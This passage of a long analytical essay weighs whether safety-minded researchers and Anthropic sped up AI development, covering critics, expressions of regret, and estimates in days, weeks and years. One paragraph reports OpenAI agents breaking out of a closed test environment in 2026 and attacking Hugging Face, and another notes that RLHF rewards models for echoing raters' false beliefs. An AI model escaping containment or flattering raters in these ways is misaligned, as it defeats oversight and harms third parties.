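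The employee who had called Ellen's essay one-sided had already listed some events that would make them leave Anthropic, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy, or misleading the public about it. After version 3.0, a critic asked why the change did not count. The critic expected to hear that Anthropic had followed its own procedure for amending the policy, and thought this would make the employee's test for leaving almost worthless, since the company could always amend a rule before breaking it.

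This is the clearest case of Anthropic weakening a promise, but it isn't yet a case of Anthropic speeding up the race. The old rule would have slowed Anthropic only if one of its models had become too dangerous for its safeguards, and the critics have not shown that this had happened by February 2026 or was about to. Anthropic also kept its Mythos models from general release that spring, so it could still choose caution without the rule, though withholding a release is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development. If a future model would have triggered the old rule and Anthropic keeps training, the change will have left people less time to make AI safer.

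### Critics who start elsewhere

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is more interested in who should control the AI race now than in whether Anthropic caused it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September call for a slower pace, Karpf (2026) argued that the head of the company currently winning the race should not write its rules. He accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his concern came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also thought that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

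Karpf focused on the plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and because regulators can fine them heavily. Without that power, he expected the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also asked who would pay them. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, he argued, many will eventually apply for a job there. If they earn as much, he thought the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company.

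Events since September have supported part of this. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research was going, and a government inspector might not have allowed that. But Amodei has since proposed legal waiting periods for every frontier company, so it is no longer fair to say that he wants the industry to regulate itself. Karpf's objection could still apply to the content of such a law, because a rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the leader's position.

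Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object to safety-minded founders for a different reason. In their 2025 book, they argue that if any company builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. On that view, a careful company with well-meaning founders is as dangerous as a careless one if it reaches superintelligence first. Yudkowsky is himself connected to the pattern Ellen describes, because he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor.

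henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, is more tentative. A member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, henryaj compares the safety researchers to Leo Szilard. Szilard realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, kept the idea quiet and urged other physicists to do the same. He pushed the United States to build the weapon only once he believed that Germany was working on one. The safety researchers, henryaj suggests, skipped the first stage. But henryaj admits that nobody knows whether AI would have developed in the same way without them, and thinks it is probably better, now that there is a race, for the United States to be ahead of China.

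These critics would not agree on a remedy. Ellen thinks the safety community should have refused to support Anthropic from the start. Karpf would leave the company in business and have regulators hold it liable for harm. Yudkowsky and Soares think stopping Anthropic would achieve little if OpenAI and Google continued. Anthropic's effect on the speed of AI development is central to Ellen's argument but hardly matters to Karpf's. Another critic thinks the company's founding probably brought powerful AI significantly closer, but that its presence speeds things up only "a little" now that several other companies are racing.

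### Who would lead without Anthropic?

Anthropic's defenders often accept that it speeds up AI but argue that its absence would be worse. One replied to Ellen that when people worried about AI refuse to work on capabilities, they mainly leave the work to researchers who care less about the danger, and any delay is a smaller effect. This person asked how much time the world would have to gain to justify leaving the frontier entirely to people who don't take the risk seriously.

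Another defender described Anthropic as a middleman between investors who want to fund AI research and researchers who want to do it. If Anthropic disappeared, the defender argued, other companies would fill that role, spend less of the money on safety, and lobby harder against regulation. Anthropic's own record on regulation is mixed. It opposed parts of California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, including enforcement before any harm had occurred, and gave the bill only weak support after it was amended.

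Jaan Tallinn, another investor in the first round, made a narrower version of this argument about his own role. He doubted that Anthropic would have had more trouble raising money without him, because well-known AI founders can always find investors, though he thought backers who cared about safety might have helped it recruit. He had spoken to Yudkowsky and Soares around the time of the investment, and the worry that he would be signalling approval made him hesitate. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

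He is probably right about the money, but his uncertainty about recruitment matters more because a frontier company depends on a small number of people with rare skills. If some of them would never have worked for OpenAI or Google, and joined Anthropic only because they trusted its backers and its promises, the middleman argument fails for them, because their work on capabilities would not have moved to another company.

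Anthropic's defenders also tend to overlook an option between racing and leaving. The company could have stayed close enough to the frontier to study dangerous models while letting others release the best products, which is roughly what Moskovitz and Gwern thought it had agreed to do. That would have kept safety-minded people at the frontier and given OpenAI less reason to hurry. It might not have worked, because Anthropic would have earned less and might have struggled to pay for the next model. The rumours of November 2022 also suggest that even an unreleased chatbot can frighten a competitor.

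## Which other participants express regret, and which do not?

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human feedback, defends RLHF more warmly than Christiano does. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano still stands behind his reasons for the work but concedes that it sped AI up. In mid-2023, when Leike was head of alignment at OpenAI, 80,000 Hours asked him to name the biggest wins in technical AI safety. He said he would probably choose RLHF if he had to pick one, and that its commercial impact "has been really good."

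Leike thought the commercial impact, which critics consider the harm, was a benefit because it proved that alignment research could improve real products. He said that aligning a superintelligent machine is such an abstract problem that people could spend years on it without measurable progress. But anyone who tried a model before and after RLHF could see the difference, and he thought this made the whole field look worth investing in, even the parts that did not work yet.

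OpenAI's behaviour at the time partly supported his view. It had just promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a project, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to align superintelligence within four years. The team lasted less than a year. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Commercial success can attract money to safety research, but it also gives a company reasons to spend that money on other things.

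Leike did not think RLHF would be enough. He told 80,000 Hours that it would stop working once people could no longer judge what an AI was doing. It also rewards a model for repeating raters' false beliefs and discourages it from telling them true things they don't know. He still found its success encouraging. In 2017 he had thought the first project was more likely than not to fall short in the time available, and InstructGPT later worked much better than he had hoped.

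He was also glad that AI had developed through language models. A few years earlier, he said, researchers had seemed likely to reach powerful AI by training programs on large collections of games. Such programs might have become very capable without understanding language or what people care about. If language models replaced a more dangerous kind of AI, they may have been worth some lost time. This argument is weaker now than in 2023 because developers have since begun training language models by trial and error on a large scale too. However, the models still start with much knowledge about people.

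Leike was less happy about how quickly businesses were adopting the technology. In March 2023 he asked on Twitter whether people could "pause and think" before a "scramble to deeply integrate" language models into the whole economy. RLHF had helped to start that scramble by making the models easier to use. In these remarks, Leike did not connect the rush that worried him with the commercial success he praised. He also told 80,000 Hours that even individual researchers can have a big effect on the direction of AI, which would make it hard for him to argue that his own work made no difference.

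Jan Leike seems not to have changed his mind about RLHF. In a later post on X, he credited it with making alignment practical for large language models, according to traeai's automated summary, *Jan Leike on X*.

### Hilton's web-browsing model

Jacob Hilton led WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that used human feedback to train a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. In 2022 he said he had wanted to explore ways of making models truthful and of helping people supervise them. Oliver Habryka thought WebGPT had done more to shorten timelines than almost any other work he had seen, and that reinforcement learning on the open internet was about the worst direction AI could take.

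Hilton agreed that his project might encourage other researchers to build AI that acts in the outside world. He took this concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that more capable models need less access to do damage, so only very tight restrictions would make anyone safer, and those would make research much more expensive. He also thought it better to discover problems while the stakes were low. He did see a reason to be careful about training models on tasks that require them to change something in the real world.

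The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had first broken out of a closed test environment and connected to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Hilton could point out that closing off the environment had not worked. Habryka could answer that capable AI agents on the internet were as dangerous as he had feared. But the incident is poor evidence about WebGPT's influence, because researchers at Facebook had published a language model with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT. Facebook's model, however, could only read what the search returned and could not click through to other pages.

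Christiano said in the same discussion that Hilton's team had asked him early on whether the risks were significant. He had told them that the case for going ahead was very strong, and he believed a convincing argument against the project would probably have stopped it. His account persuaded a critic to withdraw the accusation that OpenAI's RLHF researchers had chosen prestigious, well-paid work and invented a safety reason afterwards. The critic still thought that RLHF made alignment harder. The researchers could have been sincere and still wrong about the effects of their work, especially since Hilton's team had sought advice from a colleague who had already made a similar choice.

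John Schulman's remarks are harder to classify. In May 2024 he explained to Dwarkesh Patel how someone outside OpenAI could have built a similar chatbot, but he was not judging whether ChatGPT had been a good idea. That August he left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. After leaving OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving worked with large language models at DeepMind, partly for alignment research, so he presumably still thought the approach worthwhile at the time.

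### Leahy and the open models

In 2019, Connor Leahy, then a student in Germany, trained his own copy of GPT-2 and announced that he would release it. He decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He did not think the model was very dangerous, but he didn't want to set a precedent for overriding another team's safety concerns.

A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to reproduce GPT-3 and release their version for free. In 2021 he argued that releasing a large model would be good for safety, because researchers outside the big companies needed one to study. Academics have since used EleutherAI's models widely, so he was right about the demand. But nobody can withdraw a model once anyone can download it, and it also helps people who have no interest in safety.

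Leahy then founded Conjecture, which adopted a written policy for keeping risky research private, and in 2023 he campaigned for a halt to ever-larger training runs. Conjecture's staff told Christiano that small accelerations by safety researchers would add up. Leahy had changed his mind about what people should do next, but he may not consider EleutherAI's releases a mistake. He could think that it was sensible to release a small model in 2021 but that it would be reckless to release a much larger one.

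### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year and had considered Anthropic the more cautious company. When he left, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

Coxon had worked on pretraining, a model's initial training on huge quantities of text. This contributes to its capabilities more directly than RLHF does, so he had more reason than most to discuss his own part. In the statements quoted by The Straits Times, he accuses the companies instead. He says that "they" are gambling with "our lives," which puts him among the people in danger rather than those creating it. His resignation doesn't necessarily mean he regrets his earlier work, since he could have left because the company had become more reckless or the technology more dangerous.

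In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon already feared AI, and belonged to a network of people with similar fears, before he took either job. Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build powerful AI, is a hostile source. He presents the resignation as part of an organised media campaign, though he accepts that Coxon's fear seems "heartfelt." If Goertzel is right, Coxon entered the industry with worries like those of the RLHF researchers and ended up condemning it. But fearing AI doesn't mean that he took the jobs to make it safer, and Goertzel's account doesn't settle why he joined.

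### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known expressions of regret come from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did not begin their work for safety reasons. They spent decades developing the neural networks on which all these systems depend. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Later that month, Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work and would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop.

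Hinton's excuse is the replaceability argument that Christiano and others use in their own defence, but he seems to have found it a consolation rather than a justification. After winning a Nobel Prize in October 2024, he said that he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but regretted that his work might turn out badly. He distinguished this regret from the guilt people feel about doing something they knew at the time they shouldn't do.

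By this definition, Christiano may have regrets too. He stands behind the reasons he had in 2017, but he has guessed that the attention ChatGPT brought to AI did more harm than good. Hinton calls his attitude regret and Christiano does not, but they may disagree less than that suggests.

### Does a safety motive make regret less likely?

| What the person says about their own work | Who and when | At an AI company then? |
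|---|---|---|
| It did not speed AI up | Nobody | |
| It sped AI up, but was justified | Christiano, 2023 | No |
| | Amodei on Anthropic, 2026 | Yes |
| It sped AI up (no verdict) | Clark, 2024 | Yes |
| Regret or distress | Hinton, 2023 and 2024 | No, he had just left Google in 2023 |
| | Bengio, 2023 | No, at a university |
| Defends it for its benefits | Leahy, 2021 | EleutherAI was a volunteer group |
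| | Hilton, 2022 | Yes |
| | Leike, 2023 | Yes |
| Does not judge their own part | Schulman, 2024 | Yes |
| | Coxon, 2026 | He had just resigned |

Of the people in the table, only Hinton and Bengio express regret or distress about their own work, and neither started that work to make AI safer. Yet none of them says that their work had no effect on the speed of AI. Christiano came closest when he called RLHF "just not that important" to the commercial success of AI, but he later took that back.

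Some participants may express regret because AI progressed faster than they expected. Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and when he changed his mind, he saw his earlier work differently. Christiano had expected AI to become dangerous and had already thought about how his research might do harm. The arrival of ChatGPT gave him less reason to reconsider, because he had anticipated something like it when he made his choice.

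An admission would also be harder for a safety researcher than for Hinton, who can say that he was trying to understand the brain and that the danger was a side effect. Someone who took up RLHF to reduce the risk of catastrophe would have to say that he had increased it. People find it hard to believe that they have failed at what they were trying to do, whether or not they have.

A third explanation is selection, which does not require self-deception. Researchers who feared AI and thought early on that scaling up language models would make things worse could refuse to do it. Those who refused never became participants, so a list of participants contains mostly people who found the arguments for the work convincing.

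Lacking a safety motive is not enough to produce regret. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for much the same research, but he rejects the idea that AI will take over the world and so has little to feel guilty about. Regret seems to require a belief that the danger is real. Among people who believe it is, those who worked on safety may be less likely to express regret. The evidence for this is thin, and Hinton and Bengio differ from safety researchers in other ways. They laid foundations for the whole field, which makes it harder for them to call their own influence small, and neither had to defend an employer.

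### Who speaks, and who gets heard

Some people could not speak freely. In May 2024 Hilton disclosed that when he left OpenAI about a year earlier, he had signed an agreement not to criticise the company in order to keep shares he had already earned. The agreement also forbade him to reveal that it existed. OpenAI released him from it that month, after other former employees had made the practice public. Such an agreement doesn't forbid people to regret their own research, but a careful lawyer might advise them not to say "I helped to build something harmful" at OpenAI, because that is also a statement about the company.

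Current employees have an incentive not to express regret. Leike was recruiting for his new team during the interview in which he praised RLHF, and he urged listeners to apply. He probably meant what he said, but a manager who is recruiting is unlikely to say that his field's main achievement was a mistake.

People who leave in protest get far more attention. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), while Leike gave his verdict on RLHF in reply to a listener's question, nearly two hours into a podcast. Anyone who followed AI only through the news would conclude that most researchers regret what they have done. Readers of the safety community's forums might conclude that most do not, because people who write long posts there are often defending a decision.

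In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Their signatures don't show whether they regret their earlier work, because a person can want AI to slow down from now on and still believe that everything they did before was right. Amodei, for example, signed the petition and still defends his company's record.

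The sample is also very small. In 2022 Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 145 researchers, of whom 100 worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Hilton, Leike and Schulman are three of the 145. Neither Ryan Lowe, who put RLHF into OpenAI's products, nor Irving has a row in the table, but their absence is not evidence that they approve or disapprove of what they did. The 100 capabilities researchers matter most for judging how much a safety motive affects regret, since they did similar work at the same company, often for other reasons. Schulman is the only one of the three who might belong to that group, and he and Habryka's critics would disagree about whether he does.

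## How many days, months or years was AI brought forward?

Estimates of the acceleration differ by a factor of several hundred. Christiano guesses that his own work brought powerful AI a few days closer, while a commenter on LessWrong accused OpenAI of speeding up AI by three to seven years. Most of this gap comes from comparing different things, such as one researcher with a whole company, or the arrival of a chatbot with the arrival of powerful AI. But some of it is real disagreement, most clearly between Christiano and Habryka over a single product launch.

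### Christiano's few days

In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guesses that he accelerated AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.2 to 0.5 percent of four years is about three to seven days.

A contribution of 0.3 percent also fits his ranking of himself in the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top 10. If he was 50th, the 49 people above him each contributed at least as much, so the top 50 together contributed at least 15 percent. That sounds reasonable for a field of thousands in which a few people built the leading models.

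The percentage covers progress during those four years, and it isn't clear that the estimate of a few days includes the rush into AI after ChatGPT. Christiano writes in the same footnote that bringing the rush forward by a week would not do major harm. If the rush made progress 10 percent faster, starting it a week early would bring AI forward by less than a day. Starting it six months early would bring AI forward by more than two weeks, several times his whole estimate. His estimate therefore depends on his belief that the public would have taken notice of AI at almost the same time without his work.

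### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka started from money. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called this "totally unreasonable." He doubted that ChatGPT had added even $10 billion to OpenAI's valuation, since investors also valued its coding model, its image generator and the coming GPT-4. Habryka replied that he meant the whole industry, and that much of the extra money was probably Google's own. He then defended the figure in three steps:

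1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. About $100 billion went to new companies and the rest was spending inside giants such as Google and Microsoft.
2. Investment swings by about 50 percent from year to year, and about half of the swing depends on which products take off. Products therefore account for $50 billion (0.5 × 0.5 × 200) to $125 billion (0.5 × 0.5 × 500).
3. ChatGPT's $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of that. Habryka thought this was about right for the biggest AI product in years, and said that even 40 percent would not seem crazy.

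Another commenter thought the total was far too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion and spent twice as much on equipment as on staff, each would be paying about 55,000 people at typical salaries to work on AI, out of a total workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all the big companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies makes $150 billion, so ChatGPT's $10 billion rises to nearly 7 percent of all investment. But products would then account for only about $38 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for more than a quarter of that.

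Christiano accepted the $10 billion once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment. That is a 2 to 5 percent increase on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI 1 to 2 weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. If progress rose in proportion to money, one year of the increase would bring powerful AI 7 to 18 days closer, so Christiano was assuming that extra money buys less progress than the same amount of money already invested. He mentioned diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people, whose number can't be raised quickly by spending more. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole, including its other effects, brought powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer.

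Habryka's answer was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would speed up powerful AI 3 to 5 times as much as other AI money, because more of it would go to people trying to build powerful AI. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications does only a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on pursuing powerful AI. This could produce his multiplier if, for example, a tenth of all AI money was spent directly. The average AI dollar would then be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of a direct dollar. If half of the $10 billion ChatGPT attracted was spent directly, its average dollar would be worth 0.55 of a direct dollar, about three times as much as the average AI dollar. If nearly all of it was spent directly, the multiplier would be about five.

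Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka got the rest by arguing that the extra investment would probably attract still more, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He gave no figures for either effect. A 10 percent chance that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by a full year would add about five weeks, making the total almost exactly match his range. A 30 percent chance would add about 16 weeks, more than everything else combined.

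The multiplier is the largest step that Habryka spelled out, but the answer depends even more on replaceability, which neither he nor Christiano quantified. Christiano had called it "a huge correction term." He thought people had underestimated language models and would have found out sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which it did in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

Suppose GPT-4 would have set off the same rush. If the rush makes progress faster by a fraction s, and would otherwise have started T weeks later, powerful AI arrives

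s × T / (1 + s)

weeks sooner. The division by 1 + s is there because a later rush would also have sped up the rest of the journey. However large s is, the result can't exceed T, so ChatGPT could have brought powerful AI forward by at most 15 weeks. For Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks, the rush must have made progress 7 to 36 percent faster. For Habryka's 8 weeks, it must have more than doubled the pace, and no increase at all could produce his 16.

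Habryka's range is possible if the rush would have come much later without ChatGPT. If the rush made progress 10 percent faster, bringing AI forward by 8 weeks requires that the rush would otherwise have started 88 weeks later, and 16 weeks requires nearly three and a half years. His range is also possible if ChatGPT started a kind of race that GPT-4 would not have started. But Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023 would probably have alarmed Google even without ChatGPT. Christiano's range is therefore more believable for the launch itself, unless Microsoft acted only because of ChatGPT.

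Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after Reuters reported that it had the fastest-growing user base in history. He didn't say whether he was raising the number of dollars or the number of weeks. The report was good evidence that ChatGPT had the public's attention, but it wasn't evidence of how soon another product would have got it.

### Three to five months for Anthropic

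The only published figure for how much closer Anthropic brought powerful AI comes from a 2023 exchange between a commenter and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky had argued that a successful and careful AI company could help reduce the risk from AI. The commenter objected that such a company makes its rivals hurry. They guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant features that would not otherwise have appeared, and had brought powerful AI 3 to 5 months closer. Most of that 3 to 5 months came from their belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 early.

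Later reporting supports the commenter about ChatGPT. If it is right, rumours about Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT perhaps three and a half months earlier than it otherwise would have. But Karnofsky had called it "a big leap" to infer from a product coming out some months early that powerful AI would arrive early by the same number of months.

The commenter replied that the months were, if anything, a minimum, because an early launch brings in money, talent and demand for chips sooner, and because AI helps to build better AI. Karnofsky disagreed. He argued that research would have continued if ChatGPT had been delayed, and that the companies that mattered most were already active and had enough money to go at nearly full speed for a few months. He also thought GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Politicians would have paid attention later too, he said,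 so anyone who hopes that regulation will slow AI down should subtract something from the estimated speed-up. And he couldn't see how bringing many events forward by three months could bring the end point forward by more than three.

Karnofsky is right about the maximum, for the same reason that ChatGPT can't have brought AI forward by more than the time until a similar product would have launched. The commenter's estimate is the most an early launch could do, and only if almost everything else in AI had been held up until the launch. Lifland's 2026 forecast suggests the effect could be much smaller. In his model, when Anthropic delays training one model by six weeks, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later. If a delayed launch had worked in the same proportion, a delay of three and a half months would have set those capabilities back by about a week.

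Karnofsky did not deny that Anthropic had sped AI up. He said he had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, and had found the case for a careful AI company much weaker then than in 2023. He thought one more competitor could do less harm once ChatGPT was out, though he remained ambivalent. Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 and trained the first Claude in spring 2022, so they made their early decisions when, by Karnofsky's reasoning, the danger of starting a race was greatest.

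### Has investment since 2023 favoured either side?

In the same exchange, Karnofsky described two ways investment might respond to a product like ChatGPT. One possibility is that ChatGPT caused as much excitement as any product could, and money and staff then arrived as fast as people could move them, so an earlier launch would bring the whole boom forward. The other is that investors respond to what AI can visibly do, so ChatGPT's launch date mattered little as long as GPT-4's release date stayed the same. Karnofsky thought the truth was somewhere in between, and that revenue behaved like a mixture of the two.

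By October 2026 Anthropic alone had deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. That equals Habryka's highest estimate of the whole industry's investment in 2023, although the estimate covers a single year's spending and the deals are a set of contracts. The deals support Habryka's multiplier, because at least this part of the investment boom went to a company trying to build powerful AI. They also suggest that $10 billion was a low guess for the money that followed ChatGPT.

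But ChatGPT did not necessarily cause the investment that followed it. Investors have since seen GPT-4, reasoning models and coding tools that many companies pay for. Christiano thinks fundamentals matter more than particular events, so he would expect a boom to continue for years as the products improve. The boom would also continue if ChatGPT had started a self-sustaining race, so its length is only slight evidence for his view.

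Google's case is better evidence for Habryka's view. The company's leaders already had PaLM, but by Hao's account they didn't pool its computing power until ChatGPT, released in November 2022, alarmed them. They were responding to new competition rather than new knowledge of the technology, and a decision like that could easily have gone differently or come later.

How much later is disputed. A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (Critch, 2023) thought that OpenAI's releases had probably sped AI up overall, but that Google and others were only about six months from releasing something similar. If a similar release would have come six months later, and progress was 10 to 30 percent faster in the meantime, ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by about two to six weeks. This overlaps with Christiano's range and is below Habryka's. The size of the investment boom can't settle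 which of them is right, because the answer also depends on what investors would have done without ChatGPT.

### GPT-3 and the missing years

Estimates for OpenAI's earlier work are much longer. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, tried to work out when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3, by averaging three answers:

- The average trend in training compute reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after OpenAI published it. Cottier gave this a weight of 30 percent.
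- The largest models were often about ten times above the average trend, as Google's Meena was in January 2020. Allowing for this, a model like GPT-3 was due in late July 2020, so GPT-3 came only 2 months early. This got a weight of 50 percent.
- A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards scaling about a year early. Cottier gave this remark a weight of 20 percent.

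The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months. Cottier put the 90 percent range at 5 to 17 months, but thought it should probably be wider. The estimate depends heavily on the weights, and falls to about 5 months without the average trend, which Cottier considered a poor guide to what experts expected.

An unexpected model doesn't necessarily speed up other labs, so Cottier guessed separately that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on scaling by six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. Cottier couldn't tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the later excitement was responsible. Most of the excitement came after people with access to GPT-3 began showing on Twitter what it could do. If the excitement sped up Google and DeepMind, OpenAI's decision to let outsiders use the model mattered more than its decision to publish the paper.

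Another commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* estimated that somebody would have built a system like ChatGPT three to seven years later if OpenAI had not scaled GPT-2 up to GPT-3 and invested in RLHF. They thought few organisations were in a position to try either, and fewer would have done so soon, but they called the figure an eyeballed guess and asked for better estimates. Ellen similarly guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years.

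The longer estimates do not conflict with the claim that Google was six months from its own release. That claim applies to a world in which OpenAI had already published GPT-3 and InstructGPT and only the later products were missing, while the longer estimates are for a world without the earlier research as well. They would put the first ChatGPT-like system between late 2025 and late 2029. The later end of that range is hard to believe, given how quickly training costs were falling.

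### Comparing like with like

| Who and when | What they imagine removing or delaying | What arrives later without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, footnote added after January 2023 | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 8–16 weeks |
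| Commenter replying to Karnofsky, 2023 | Anthropic, over nine months | Powerful AI | 3–5 months |
| Lifland, 2026 | Six weeks of training on one Anthropic model | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Lifland, 2026 | Immediate use of new Anthropic models in research (a 14-day wait each time) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Cottier, 2022 | GPT-3 | A model like GPT-3, as experts expected it | 11 months (5–17) |
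| Cottier, 2022 | Knowledge of GPT-3 | Scaling at Google and DeepMind | 6 months (1–18) |
| Researcher quoted by Cottier, 2022 | GPT-3 | Scaling at other laboratories | About a year |
| Commenter on Critch's post, 2023 | OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Similar releases by Google and others | About 6 months |
| Another commenter on Critch's post, 2023 | OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and RLHF | A ChatGPT-like system | 3–7 years |
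| Ellen, 2025 | OpenAI | A ChatGPT-like product | At least a few years |

With one exception, the estimates of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive are in days, weeks or months, and only those for chatbots run to years. The exception is the commenter who guessed three to seven years and also counted them as time lost before powerful AI, which depends on the assumption that new ideas, rather than computing power, determine when it arrives.

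The commenter explained this assumption with two deliberately extreme cases. If the price of computing power alone determines when powerful AI arrives, OpenAI's work produced GPT-3 and GPT-4 earlier but did not change that arrival date. If progress depends only on a series of ideas, each building on the last, an idea that comes three years early can bring everything after it forward by three years. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second case. But GPT-3 needed both the idea of scaling and a huge supercomputer, and later models have needed far more computing power. The more often limited computing power has held researchers back, the less of that three-year gain would remain by the time powerful AI arrives.

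Christiano's figures for ChatGPT give a rough way to estimate how much releasing a model early brings powerful AI forward. If ChatGPT launched 15 weeks early and brought powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer, each of those 15 weeks brought it closer by between a fifteenth and about a quarter of a week. Rival laboratories' records suggest that a model comparable to GPT-3 would have appeared six months to three years later without the safety researchers. At Christiano's rate, a six-month delay in that model would have delayed powerful AI by about two to seven weeks, and a three-year delay by about two and a half to ten months. Habryka's lowest figure for ChatGPT implies a rate of just over a half, which turns three years into about a year and seven months. GPT-3 may have had a different effect from ChatGPT, and Habryka thought that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done more to increase investment.

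These figures are much larger than Christiano's few days because they describe what a whole group did. In 2025, soon after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* what would happen if everybody who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work. He expected a slight slowdown if they did so then, because other companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He thought the slowdown would have been bigger, but still moderate, if they had done so ten years earlier. He said safety researchers were often the first to notice what AI could do, but others were probably not far behind.

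Karnofsky gave no number, but a moderate slowdown could mean a few months and is unlikely to mean seven years. The early scaling work as a whole most plausibly brought AI forward by between a few weeks and a year. An estimate of a few days is too low unless others were about to do the same work or chips were almost all that mattered. An estimate of several years would be right only if nobody else would have scaled up language models for most of the 2020s and very little else was holding AI back.

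## Is faster progress early on safer later?

Even if the early scaling work brought powerful AI forward by as much as a year, it may not have made the world more dangerous. A delay might have made later progress more abrupt, and so more dangerous. Researchers also might not yet have been able to use the extra time well. Christiano has made both arguments in defence of RLHF. Amodei made the second in September 2026, when he explained why he had not wanted to slow down sooner.

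### Christiano's overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential that lets AI progress jump once somebody exploits it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano described an overhang mostly of attention and money, rather than the idle chips people usually mean. He wrote that if developers avoid RLHF, people will underestimate AI for longer, so progress will be slower now but more abrupt when they realise their mistake. He also wrote that if companies put off scaling, their spending will later rise faster from a lower level. He thought it "significantly better" for the training runs that produce powerful AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

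Suppose no company could raise more than $100 billion for a single training run. Developers who start from $1 billion runs can still increase spending a hundredfold, while those who start from $10 billion can increase it only tenfold. If they reach the limit in two years, spending grows tenfold a year from the lower starting point and about threefold a year from the higher one. Safety researchers would find it easier to keep up with the slower growth.

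Christiano expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

### How big a jump could stored chips cause?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to estimate this. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

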